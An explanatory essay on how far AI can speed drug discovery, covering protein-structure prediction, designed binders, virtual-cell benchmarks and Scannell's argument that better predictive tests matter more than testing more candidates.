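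Evolution supplied more evidence about how proteins fold. Suppose the amino acids at positions 30 and 85 touch in the folded protein, and opposite electric charges hold them together. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 30 may make the protein unstable unless position 85 changes too. The two positions therefore tend to change together over millions of years, and a program can infer that they touch by comparing the protein across thousands of species. Proteins' shapes also change more slowly than their sequences. Deep Phenotype cites research showing that proteins that share only 20–25% of their amino acids routinely fold in the same way, so the measured structure of a bacterial protein can help predict the structure of a human one.

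Researchers also had a fair test of progress in CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so teams cannot tune their programs to the answers. Teams predict the shapes from the sequences, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids lie close to their measured positions. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4, close to the accuracy of many laboratory measurements.

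In outline, AlphaFold 2 works as follows:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that matching positions share a column. It also looks for similar proteins whose structure is known.
2. A neural network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, which comes to represent how the two are placed relative to each other. It repeatedly updates the table from the aligned sequences and the sequences from the table. It also compares entries with one another, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C.
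3. Another part of the network turns the table into positions for the atoms.
4. AlphaFold passes its answer through the network several more times to refine it, then estimates how reliable each part of the structure is.

AlphaFold's developers trained the network by adjusting its weights to reduce the difference between its predictions and measured structures. Deep Phenotype reports that the public AlphaFold database now holds more than 214 million predicted structures.

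A protein's predicted shape can replace some measurements, but it isn't enough to determine what the protein does or which drugs will work on it. Constantin describes an experiment in which researchers used both measured and predicted structures to search for molecules that bind. About half of the molecules they selected with each kind of structure did bind. However, searches with the predicted structures missed many molecules already known to bind.

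AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Constantin puts its accuracy on such interactions at nearly 80% at best, which is high enough for choosing which candidates to test but too low to replace the tests. Small molecules are harder to predict because they have no common ancestry to learn from. In the BELKA competition, contestants trained models on molecules built around one chemical core, then predicted which molecules with a different core would bind. Even the winners did no better than chance on the new structures.

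### From a target to a binding protein

Predicting the shape of an existing protein helps researchers to design new ones. To make a protein that binds a chosen target, a team typically goes through these steps:

1. The team obtains the target's structure, measured or predicted, and chooses the part of its surface where the new protein should attach.
2. A generative model proposes shapes that fit there. Many such models start with atoms in random positions and remove the randomness in small steps until a plausible protein remains.
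3. The same model or another one chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape.
4. A structure predictor checks each design, and the team discards those that it does not expect to fold or bind as intended.
5. The team orders DNA for the best designs and puts it into cells, which make the proteins.
6. In the assay, the team fixes either the target or the design to a sensor, adds the other, and records how much sticks and how quickly it comes off.

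The assay gives a *dissociation constant*, the concentration at which the binder occupies half of the target molecules. A lower value means tighter binding. Many useful drugs have values of a few nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre).

Antibodies, the immune system's binders, are especially useful as drugs but also very hard to design. They bind their targets mainly with flexible loops. The immune system creates and modifies these loops within a person's lifetime, so comparing species reveals little about how a particular antibody fits its target. Researchers also design nanobodies, smaller binders based on antibodies from camels and their relatives.

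Hit rates for such designs rose sharply in 2025. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), Chai Discovery reported that 16% of the antibodies and nanobodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound their targets, by its account more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods. *BoltzGen* (2025) introduced an open-source model from an MIT-led team, which tested it on targets unlike any protein with a known binder structure. Later that year, the company Nabla Bio reported results for its antibody model, JAM-2. The table adds an earlier, easier case that Constantin describes, in which the model RFdiffusion designed proteins to hold nickel ions.

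| System | Targets | Designs tested | Result | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | nickel ions | 44 | 37 designs (84%) | bound nickel |
| Chai-2, antibodies and nanobodies | 52 | up to 20 per target | 16% of designs; at least one hit for 50% of targets | measurable binding |
| BoltzGen, nanobodies and other proteins | 9 unfamiliar proteins | up to 15 of each type per target | hits for about two thirds of targets | nanomolar binding |
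| JAM-2, antibodies and nanobodies | 16 | a few dozen per target | 18% of antibodies and 39% of nanobodies; hits for every target | measurable binding |

These rates are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own targets and its own threshold. An average can also hide large differences between targets. If every Chai-2 design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would produce at least one hit for 97% of targets, but the actual figure was 50%. Chai-2 must therefore have done much better on some targets than on others. For the targets with at least one hit, roughly a third of its designs bound. A company interested in one target needs to know which group that target belongs to.

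Even so, a laboratory that needs only 20 designs can make and test them all in one round. Chai's round took less than two weeks from design to result. Older methods often screened thousands or millions of candidates, or relied on an animal's immune system to produce an antibody. A team still has to run physical tests, but may now need only one round to get a first binder.

Drug Target Review (2026) reports that Novo Nordisk and two other companies have tested binders designed with Nvidia's Proteina-Complexa model, but gives no hit rates. In other work it describes, one model produced enzymes that outperformed both natural versions and versions improved by laboratory evolution. Another model altered the gene-editing protein Cas9 so that it cut DNA up to 50 times faster in tests on the contents of broken-open human cells. Inside a living cell, the altered protein would also have to reach the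 DNA, get past the proteins that package it, and avoid cutting in the wrong place.

### Why a binder is not yet a drug

A drug must reach its target at a high enough concentration without acting too strongly on anything else. The share of a target that a simple binder occupies is

share occupied = concentration ÷ (concentration + dissociation constant)

Suppose a molecule has a dissociation constant of 1 nanomolar for a target in the brain, and a dose produces a concentration of 10 nanomolar in the blood. If the brain had the same concentration, the molecule would occupy 91% of the target there. But many drugs enter the brain poorly. If the concentration there is only 1% of that in the blood, or 0.1 nanomolar, the molecule occupies 9% of the target.

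Doctors could raise the dose a hundredfold. The molecule would then occupy 91% of its target in the brain, but its concentration in the blood would be 1,000 nanomolar. If it also binds a heart protein 100 times more weakly than its target, with a dissociation constant of 100 nanomolar, the fraction of that protein it occupies would rise from 9% to 91%. A molecule that binds its target very well may therefore have no dose that is both safe and useful.

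Enzymes in the liver also break the drug down, sometimes into harmful products, and the kidneys remove it. A designed protein may clump in storage or provoke an immune reaction. A molecule that binds firmly may attach to a part of the target that doesn't affect its function, or block a target that needed activating. Even a drug that works as intended may not help the patient, because the target was not driving the disease.

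These extra requirements help explain why, as Bender's Perspective notes, a million or more active molecules are known but only a few thousand drugs are marketed. Nobody tried to turn most of those molecules into medicines, so the gap isn't a failure rate. According to the Perspective's supplement, finding a binder involves only some of the properties a drug needs. Shaywitz says much AI work still concentrates on binding because it has plentiful data and is easier to model.

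AI can help with some of the other requirements. Enzymes called cytochrome P450s break down most small-molecule drugs, and a drug that blocks them can make a patient's other medicines build up to dangerous levels. In one competition, more than 270 participants predicted how strongly 750 compounds would block four of these enzymes, while the organisers kept the measurements secret. Inductive (2026), which won, credits a large collection of pooled laboratory data, and its co-founder calls data the bottleneck in AI for chemistry. The result comes from a company press release and is a ranking rather than an error rate. But the competition's format resembles CASP, and it works because a laboratory can measure enzyme blocking in a dish.

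Laboratory dish tests can't measure everything that matters in a body. An AI system called CAMPER designed a short protein fragment that kills a drug-resistant bacterium. Drug Target Review reports that the fragment reduced the number of bacteria about 300-fold when applied to the skin of mice to prevent infection. A mirror-image version reduced an established infection about 23-fold. These results are encouraging for a designed molecule, but antibiotics that work in mice have often failed in people.

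### Why nobody can simulate a cell from its equations

Engineers trust a simulator when they know the equations, can measure the inputs, and have compared the output with experiments. Simulations of cells don't fully meet any of these conditions.

Biologists know the physical laws that govern a cell's atoms, and *molecular dynamics* applies them directly. It calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms for about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), and repeats. Simulating one microsecond takes 500 million steps. If a computer can simulate a microsecond of one protein's motion in a day, one second would take about 2,700 years, and the roughly 24 hours between two divisions of a human cell would take about 240 million years. A whole cell also has far more atoms than a protein, around 100 trillion. Special-purpose machines are much faster, but still far too slow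 to simulate a whole cell for that long.

Engineers don't need to simulate individual air molecules because the Navier–Stokes equations describe the air's average behaviour. Nobody has found similarly general equations for a cell. Biologists can write an equation for each known chemical reaction in a cell, but they don't know all the reactions. Each equation also needs a rate and the amounts of the substances involved, and biologists have measured few of these values inside living human cells.

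The measurements they do have are incomplete. The most common method estimates how active each gene is by counting a cell's RNA molecules, the working copies of its genes. Cellular Intelligence, a company that builds cell models, reports that many technologies capture fewer than half of the RNA molecules in a cell. The process also destroys the cell, so researchers must compare treated cells with similar untreated ones instead of measuring the same cell before and after treatment.

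Those cells may not be as similar as they look. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cells for Microscopy Assays* points out that a cell's response often depends on factors researchers did not record, such as its surroundings or how close it is to dividing. If a drug kills half the cells in a dish and leaves the rest unharmed, a model that predicts the average will describe a half-damaged cell that does not exist. Results also depend on the cell type and the laboratory. Shaywitz notes that the same experiment on the same type of cell can give a materially different result in another laboratory because a seemingly incidental detail turns out to matter.

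### Simple predictions against deep learning

Researchers can't compute a cell's behaviour from equations, so they have tried to learn it from data. They hope to build a virtual cell, a model that predicts how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change. For training they use experiments that raise or lower the activity of chosen genes, often with the gene-editing technology CRISPR, and then measure the RNA of thousands of individual cells. Each change to a gene's activity is called a *perturbation*. Several groups have trained large neural networks on the RNA of millions of cells, hoping these *foundation models* would learn general rules, as language models do from text.

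*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately crude predictions. The first test used data from a leukaemia cell line in which scientists had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 genes in pairs. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict gene activity for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

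One of the crude methods, the *additive baseline*, adds the two separate effects. Suppose a gene's activity is 5.0 on a logarithmic scale in untreated cells, 6.0 after scientists boost gene A, and 5.5 after they boost gene B. The baseline predicts 6.5 when they boost both. All seven deep-learning models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

The sum cannot predict when two genes together will have a surprising effect, so a sophisticated model ought to be useful there. The 124,000 measurements included 5,035 such surprises. No model identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline in effect flags a surprise wherever the sum predicts a large effect. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and they were usually wrong when they did.

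In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing single genes that they had never seen changed. No deep-learning model consistently beat either of two baselines: the average response to all the perturbations in the training data, and a linear model, which multiplies and adds a small number of values for each gene. A linear model did win consistently once it had learned from perturbations in a different cell line, whereas the foundation models had gained very little from exposure to millions of undisturbed cells.

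Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation for the results. The team acknowledges using only four datasets, but other groups have reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at Pfizer, found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the leading deep-learning methods. *Systema* found simple averages comparable to existing models across ten datasets.

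### The argument over how to score the models

The main rebuttal is that these comparisons used poor measures. Most perturbations strongly affect only a few genes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 genes each change by one unit and the rest don't change. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 20. A model that predicts all 20 changes exactly, but is off by 0.2 on each of the other 980 genes, has an error of about 39, so it scores worse despite correctly predicting the changes biologists care about. Models trained on such a measure also learn to predict something close to the average every time. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that giving more weight to the genes that respond improves the models.

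*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a preprint from the company Shift Bioscience, attributes most of the negative findings to the measures rather than the models. According to Drug Discovery News' *Shift Bioscience demonstrates improved metric calibration enhances virtual cell model performance*, the team examined 14 datasets and chose measures that could distinguish informative predictions from uninformative ones. On those measures, the models consistently beat the average, the untreated cells and a linear baseline.

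Some measures can also make a model look better than it is. Many perturbations put cells under similar stress, so if a model predicts the same stress response every time, its predictions will correlate well with the results. Slides from EMBL (2025), the European laboratory where Huber works, show how these shared changes inflate one popular score, and describe using the average perturbed cell as the baseline instead.

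The rebuttal has a good point about measurement, but better measures have not settled the question in the models' favour. *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines*, a preprint from April 2026, gave more weight to the genes that respond and calibrated its scores for each perturbation. Across seven datasets, complex models still often failed to beat simple linear ones by a meaningful amount. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reviews both sides and describes the question as open. The evidence fits well with the narrower conclusion in *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* that size and extensive prior training alone don't make a model generalise to new perturbations, though this doesn't show that deep learning cannot work.

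*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three simple baselines, on several measures. When the models predicted how immune cells from new donors would respond, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.9 for all nine, but the predicted list of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the true list by only about 35%. When they predicted the effects of altering pairs of genes, the overlap was below 20% for every model, even when the training data included both genes altered separately or in other pairs.

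The models also had trouble predicting the effects of drugs. A company looking for the right dose would need to know both whether a drug makes a gene more or less active and by how much. For compounds with unfamiliar chemical cores, two of the models got the direction right for affected genes about 81% of the time, but predicted responses less than a third as large as the real ones. A simple additive model got the overall size about right, but got the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

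More data did not always help either. Mao and colleagues trained models on data from two earlier studies and tested them on a third study's results for the same cell line. Adding one dataset improved all six reported measures, but adding another dataset from the same study made all six worse.

### A public competition for virtual cells

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, set up the Virtual Cell Challenge to do for cells what CASP had done for proteins. For the first round, in 2025, it measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after reducing the activity of 300 genes. The organisers gave teams the results for 150 genes, used 50 more for a live leaderboard, and kept 100 for the final test, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Arc Institute launches Virtual Cell Challenge*.

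More than 300 teams made final submissions to Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concludes that models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines on every measure, though they had improved at telling perturbations apart and identifying the affected genes. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine entered a regression method first described in 1970 and reports in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) that it finished 15th.

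Contestants soon found faults in the scoring. Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline, but the rules did not penalise this, so leading teams ignored the measure. Teams could also raise another score by exaggerating their predictions. The organisers responded by adding a prize based on seven measures. CASP's score is harder to exploit, since a model can hardly place all the atoms correctly without having solved the problem.

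In 2026 the organisers made the task harder and more useful. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams received only the undisturbed state of six cell lines and a list of genes, and had to predict what would happen when Arc reduced each gene's activity. Three lines counted towards the leaderboard and three towards the final ranking. Biologists often have to predict from undisturbed cells alone, because many of the cells they want to study, such as rare cells or those in diseased tissue, do not survive well enough in a dish for large experiments.

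A laboratory at Illumina, which makes DNA-sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell competition in November 2026. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives its score as 0.4399 and, in the headline, reports that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. The score combines several measures, so it doesn't mean that 44% of the predictions were right. Illumina attributes the win to a new algorithm and its Billion Cell Atlas, a growing collection of perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines. Illumina has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells the equipment for such experiments, but the explanation agrees with the earlier finding that data from interventions helped more than data from undisturbed cells.

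Other results from late 2026 are mixed. Google DeepMind claims in *CellGemma* that its new open model captures nearly 50% more biological signal than a simple statistical average, but that average is an easier baseline than a linear model trained on perturbations. The company's academic partners also obtained a useful result by using the model to find drugs that made resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immune therapy in the laboratory.

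In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a simple linear method beat every deep-learning variant tested on perturbations from a widely used dataset. The best deep-learning variant's predictions had a correlation of 0.207 with the actual changes in gene activity, where 1 would be perfect. A method that copies the response to similar known perturbations reached 0.211. It would have reached 0.592 if it had used the actual responses to choose the most similar known perturbations. The existing data therefore contain a good deal of information that current models fail to use, and better models could improve predictions without new experiments. But even perfect matching would leave much of the response unexplained.

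### Hundreds of millions of cells, few conditions

Daphne Koller's explanation is that biologists have measured many cells, but in few situations. The largest public collection of human single-cell data held 93.6 million unique cells in October 2024, according to Deep Phenotype. Most of these cells were undisturbed, so the data show what cells look like but little about what an intervention would do. The largest drug screen measured more than 100 million cells but covered about 1,100 treatments in 50 cancer cell lines, or roughly 55,000 combinations with almost 2,000 cells each.

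Humans have about 19,400 genes that code for proteins, and one atlas distinguishes 475 cell types. Switching off each gene in each cell type would require about 9 million experiments. Switching off each pair of genes would require about 90 billion, and neither figure includes different doses, times or diseases. Deep Phenotype compares the 9 million with the roughly 10,000 perturbations tested so far and estimates a gap of about a thousandfold.

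That probably overstates the gap for single genes, because scientists have tested many of the same genes in several kinds of cell. The seven screens listed in Xaira Therapeutics' *Dataset* add up to about 91,000 combinations of gene and cell context, or 1% of the 9 million. If Illumina tested every gene in 200 cell lines, it would cover almost 4 million combinations. Many of those cells would still be adapted to growing in a dish, and the gap for pairs of genes would remain enormous.

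Protein researchers needed far fewer measurements to succeed. Deep Phenotype compares the AlphaFold database, which takes up one or two terabytes, with the 10 to 50 terabytes of single-cell data that have not been enough to predict how cells behave. The real gap is larger, because most of the AlphaFold database consists of the finished model's predictions, and the developers trained the model mainly on a much smaller set of measured structures. The model could learn general rules from those structures because proteins fold by the same physics in every species. A liver cell's response to a drug is a much less reliable guide to a neuron's response.

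Governments and companies are now paying for broader measurements. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (October 2026) announced $1.8 billion in funding, data, computing and new technology, partly to record the responses of many more cell types under many more conditions. Cellular Intelligence's study of more than 2,000 combinations of models, tasks and noise levels suggests that some of this money should go towards better measurements, because collecting data on more cells may not make up for the RNA that current methods miss.

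By Shaywitz's account, Koller favours models of particular parts of biology, built from experiments chosen for one disease. She doesn't think drug developers must fill in the whole table. A team studying a liver disease could test a few hundred relevant genes in a few types of liver cell, which would take thousands of experiments rather than millions. The team would still have to find out whether those cells behave as they do in a patient's liver.

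## Why laboratory results predict patients poorly

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, falling about a hundredfold overall. In 2012, Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who now runs a drug company, named this trend *Eroom's law*. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, a reference to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

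The fall is surprising because researchers' tools improved enormously over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s. Screening a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. Yet drug candidates became more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s.

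The decline has stopped since 2010 but has not reversed. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell said the number of drugs per billion dollars has stayed roughly flat. Approvals did increase from about 2012. Scannell and Bosley attribute this partly to rare diseases and cancer subtypes with simple genetic causes, which researchers can reproduce fairly well in the laboratory.

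Scannell originally gave four reasons for the decline. New drugs compete with a growing stock of cheap old ones, regulators and the public accept less risk than they used to, companies spent too freely, and they overestimated the benefit of faster laboratory methods. His later work with Bosley develops the last point, suggesting that the tests companies use to choose drugs have become worse, on average, at predicting what will help patients.

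Laboratory results could become worse at predicting what happens in patients even if no individual test got worse. Researchers had good laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, and used them to find safe and effective drugs. Once those drugs were available as cheap generics, companies had little reason to keep using the models. Cancer researchers had much poorer models and found fewer good drugs, so they kept using those models for decades. Companies also used to try drugs in people much earlier. *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) notes that researchers discovered every major class of antidepressant by giving compounds to people and watching what happened. Stricter ethical standards have since ruled out most testing of that kind.

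### How much a better test is worth

Scannell and Bosley treat drug development as a search through many candidates, which may be targets or molecules. Each candidate has a true benefit to patients, which nobody knows yet. Researchers score the candidates using a proxy, such as a mouse study, and develop those that score highest. The proxy's predictive validity is the correlation, *r*, between the scores and the true benefits. If *r* is 1, the proxy ranks the candidates perfectly, and if *r* is 0, it does no better than choosing at random.

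The main finding of *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, 2022) is that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation (*r*) between a proxy and results in patients by 0.1 can matter more than testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. In one example, one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to succeed. If a team selects about the top one in 10,000 using a proxy with an *r* of 0.4, its choice has a 5% chance of being good enough. With an *r* of 0.5, the chance is 10%. To get the same improvement without a better proxy, the team would have to test about 40 times as many candidates.

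A simplified version shows why. Suppose that benefits and scores both follow bell curves, and measure them in standard deviations from the average candidate. A candidate with a score of *s* then has an expected benefit of *r* × *s*. A team that tests *N* candidates and picks the top scorer can therefore expect:

expected benefit = *r* × expected highest of *N* scores

The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24, and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.85. The top score grows slowly with the number of candidates because extreme values are rare on a bell curve. With an *r* of 0.6, the best of 1,000 candidates has an expected benefit of 0.6 × 3.24 = 1.94. With an *r* of 0.5, the team has to test 10,000 candidates to reach about the same result, 0.5 × 3.85 = 1.93.

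| Candidates tested | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 1.94 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 1.93 | 2.31 | 3.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 3.89 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 2.65 | 3.18 | 4.24 |

Improving a proxy helps more when the current one is poor. Raising *r* from 0.2 to 0.3 helps as much as testing 1,000 times as many candidates, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 helps only as much as testing four or five times as many. The table also shows how a modest decline in test quality could have cancelled out decades of faster screening. The best of 10 million candidates at an *r* of 0.3 is slightly worse than the best of 1,000 at 0.5.

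### What this means for AI that multiplies candidates

An AI system that only supplies more candidates will help least where the tests are worst. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the expected benefit by 0.2 when *r* is 0.2, and by 0.8 when *r* is 0.8. Scannell told Lubroth that an AI supplied with results from bad laboratory models will only produce wrong answers faster.

Most candidates that pass a poor test are bad because good candidates are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 candidates would work in patients, and a test passes 80% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It passes 80 good candidates and 4,995 bad ones, so fewer than 2% of those that pass would work. If AI supplies ten times as many candidates of the same quality, ten times as many good and bad ones pass. The team can then set a stricter pass mark, but this helps only if the highest-scoring candidates are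 more likely to work in patients than the others that pass.

More candidates are still worth having if they cost almost nothing. At an *r* of 0.5, a tenfold increase in *N* helps as much as raising *r* to 0.6, and it may be much easier to achieve. But *N* counts only the candidates that the team has scored with the proxy. If the proxy is a mouse study, *N* is the number of molecules the team can test in mice, even if an AI system could propose a billion overnight. The team could score the rest by computer, but that score is another proxy with its own *r*.

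### Antibacterial drugs: a few hundred dyes against ten million compounds

Scannell and colleagues illustrate the model with the history of antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes on bacteria in dishes and on infected mice. In 1932 he found one that protected the mice but had no effect in the dish, because it becomes active only after the body converts it. A team that tested only in dishes would have rejected it. Further work on the dye led to Prontosil, which doctors used against streptococcal infections.

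By 1995, companies had largely switched to screening huge collections of compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such screens, each with up to 500,000 compounds, and found five promising leads but no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in patients. In all, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens on 60 targets without finding a credible candidate.

A compound that blocks an isolated protein is useless if it can't reach that protein inside a living bacterium. Bacteria have barriers that keep many compounds out and pumps that remove others. Bacteria may also need some proteins less in an animal than in a laboratory dish. Domagk tested for all of these problems at once by using infected mice, since a compound could protect a mouse only if it reached the bacteria and harmed them there.

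If Domagk's tests had an *r* of 0.8 and the later screens an *r* of 0.2, the top-scoring of his 200 dyes would have about twice the expected benefit of the top-scoring compound out of 10 million. But nobody has measured either correlation, so the calculation shows only that poor tests could explain the later screens' failure. Those screens may also have failed because the companies' collections contained many compounds unsuited to killing bacteria, and because the companies wanted drugs that worked against many species, which are harder to find. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk had even fewer kinds of compound to choose from, and that companies used tests much like his to find many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and 1960s.

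Researchers have since returned to screening compounds on live bacteria, and can now test very large numbers of compounds this way. This gives them a higher *r* while keeping *N* large.

### Hepatitis C: a new test, then a cure

Scientists isolated the hepatitis C virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells. The infected cells produced so little virus that researchers often couldn't tell new viral RNA from the RNA they had put in. They could test drugs on isolated viral proteins, but such tests are usually much worse at predicting what will work in patients.

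About ten years later, Volker Lohmann and his colleagues created the *replicon*, a shortened version of the virus's genome that keeps the instructions for copying its RNA but not those for building the outer parts of the virus. Researchers can add a firefly gene that makes a cell glow during copying, so they can quickly see whether a drug stops it. Companies used replicons to discover most of the first drugs that act directly on the virus, and to improve all of them before human trials. These drugs cure the infection quickly, and they replaced a treatment that often failed and that many patients could barely tolerate.

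A replicon is less realistic than a complete virus, but it gives consistent results and includes the process that the drugs need to block. A useful test therefore has to include the part of a disease that determines whether a drug works, but not the whole disease. Researchers knew what that part was for hepatitis C.

### Stroke and cancer: tests of something slightly different

Few of the stroke drugs tested in patients have clearly worked, even though researchers seemed to understand stroke well too. Most strokes happen when a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain, and scientists can block an animal's blood vessels in the same way. A 2007 review quoted by Scannell and colleagues counted at least 883 drugs that had shown some evidence of benefit in animals. Of these, 97 had reached human trials, and only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase clearly worked.

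The animal studies differed from the human trials in ways that mattered. In 19 published animal studies of the drug tirilazad, researchers typically gave it 10 minutes after the stroke began, but patients in the failed trials typically received it after five hours. Many animal studies measured the size of the damaged area, while the trials measured how well patients recovered. White matter, which carries signals between brain regions, also makes up about half of a human brain but less than a tenth of a rat's.

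For decades, cancer researchers tested drugs mainly on fast-growing cancer cells. Many of the drugs they chose worked well against fast-growing cancers, including childhood leukaemias, but did little for most people with advanced cancer. Some blood cancers double in size every one to four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The same test can therefore have a high *r* for one cancer and a low *r* for another.

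Some laboratory findings don't hold up in a second laboratory. *Managing risks in drug discovery* cites an attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, in which researchers could reproduce the main findings of only six. Random error also limits how well a test can predict patient benefit. If it reduces the correlation between repeated runs of a test to 0.5, the test's correlation with patient benefit can't exceed about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Repeating the test many times and averaging the results would remove that limit, but a test in rats could still predict patient benefit poorly because rat brains differ from human brains.

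### Evidence from people's genes

Human genetics provides a proxy from people rather than animals. If people who inherit a less active version of a gene rarely get a certain disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein may protect others. Researchers find links between genes and disease by studying *Mendelian* diseases, which result from a fault in a single gene, or through *genome-wide association studies*, which compare many people's DNA to find small differences associated with common diseases.

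*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from development programmes added to an industry database since 2000. About 7% had genetic support, meaning that a study had linked the target's gene to the same disease or a very similar one. Among the pairs that reached Phase I, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to a marketed drug as those without it. The figure was 3.7 when the genetic link came from a Mendelian disease.

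The advantage was largest in Phases II and III, when trials test whether a drug works, so genetics probably helps companies choose better targets. It also varied by area of medicine, exceeding threefold for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases. But most drugs with genetic support still fail. If a programme without genetic support has a 9% chance of success, one with it has about a 23% chance.

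In most of these cases, researchers discovered the genetic link after the drug programme had begun. This makes it less likely that companies simply put more effort into the supported programmes. But as *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out, it also leaves open how much companies will gain by using genetics to choose targets in advance. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that Mendelian evidence did. The recent review *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* reports that about 60% of the drugs approved in the decade before 2022 had human genetic support. Genetics did not necessarily lead to their discovery, since the links may have been found later.

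A genetic link is also far from a guarantee that a gene will make a good drug target. Minikel and colleagues found that four of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence for type 2 diabetes (21%) were targets of marketed drugs. Of the 217 genes that genome-wide studies had linked to the disease before 2020, only one (0.46%) was the target of a marketed drug and had no Mendelian evidence. Newer, larger studies found another 645 genes, and two of these (0.31%) were targets of marketed drugs. Developers will probably make drugs for more of these genes in time, but AI systems that search genetic data for targets will have to sort through hundreds of weak candidates to find each good one.

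### Many drugs for the same targets

Companies tend to choose targets that already have good evidence, so they often choose the same ones. Shaywitz reports Daphne Koller's finding that, among drugs in development in 2024, 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings, and each had more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets companies took up each year had fallen sharply.

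The model's formula assumes that each candidate is an independent attempt, but fifty drugs for the same target are not independent. If the target has little to do with the disease, all fifty will probably fail. Suppose the choice of target accounts for 80% of the variation in benefit and the choice of molecule for the other 20%. Even with a perfect test, the best of a million molecules for one randomly chosen target would have an expected benefit of 2.2. A team could do as well with about 40 molecules if each had a different, unrelated target. The 80% figure is illustrative, but the example shows why better molecular design can't make up for a poor choice of target.

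liangchang, in *The Anti-Scaling Law in Biology*, argues that AI could make crowding worse before it improves drug development. Companies have already found and made drugs for the targets with the strongest evidence, and the evidence for the others is weaker. Minikel and colleagues give some reason to be more hopeful. They estimate that companies have tested only about 1% of the genetically supported pairs of gene and disease in people. Many of the rest will be hard to turn into drugs, but some of the neglected ones concern proteins that companies already know how to reach. Of 1,147 targets that had reached human trials and had genetic support for at least one disease, companies had tried only a third for any disease that the genetics supported.

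### How far to trust the model

Assuming a bell curve may understate the value of a large search. If a few molecules are much better than a bell curve predicts, and the test can recognise them, finding one could justify testing millions of others. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, and the results were often but not always similar. They limit their claims to the stages before human trials, when fewer than about one candidate in ten would succeed. In later trials, where good candidates are more common, a small improvement in *r* matters less.

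The model may also overestimate the benefit of large searches, because it keeps *r* constant however many candidates a team tests. A strong search tends to find cases where the test is wrong, as it does with a faulty scoring program. For example, a compound may get the highest score in a cell test because it damages all cells, including the cancer cells that the researchers are counting. A test that predicts benefit fairly well for ordinary candidates might therefore predict it poorly for the extreme ones that an AI selects.

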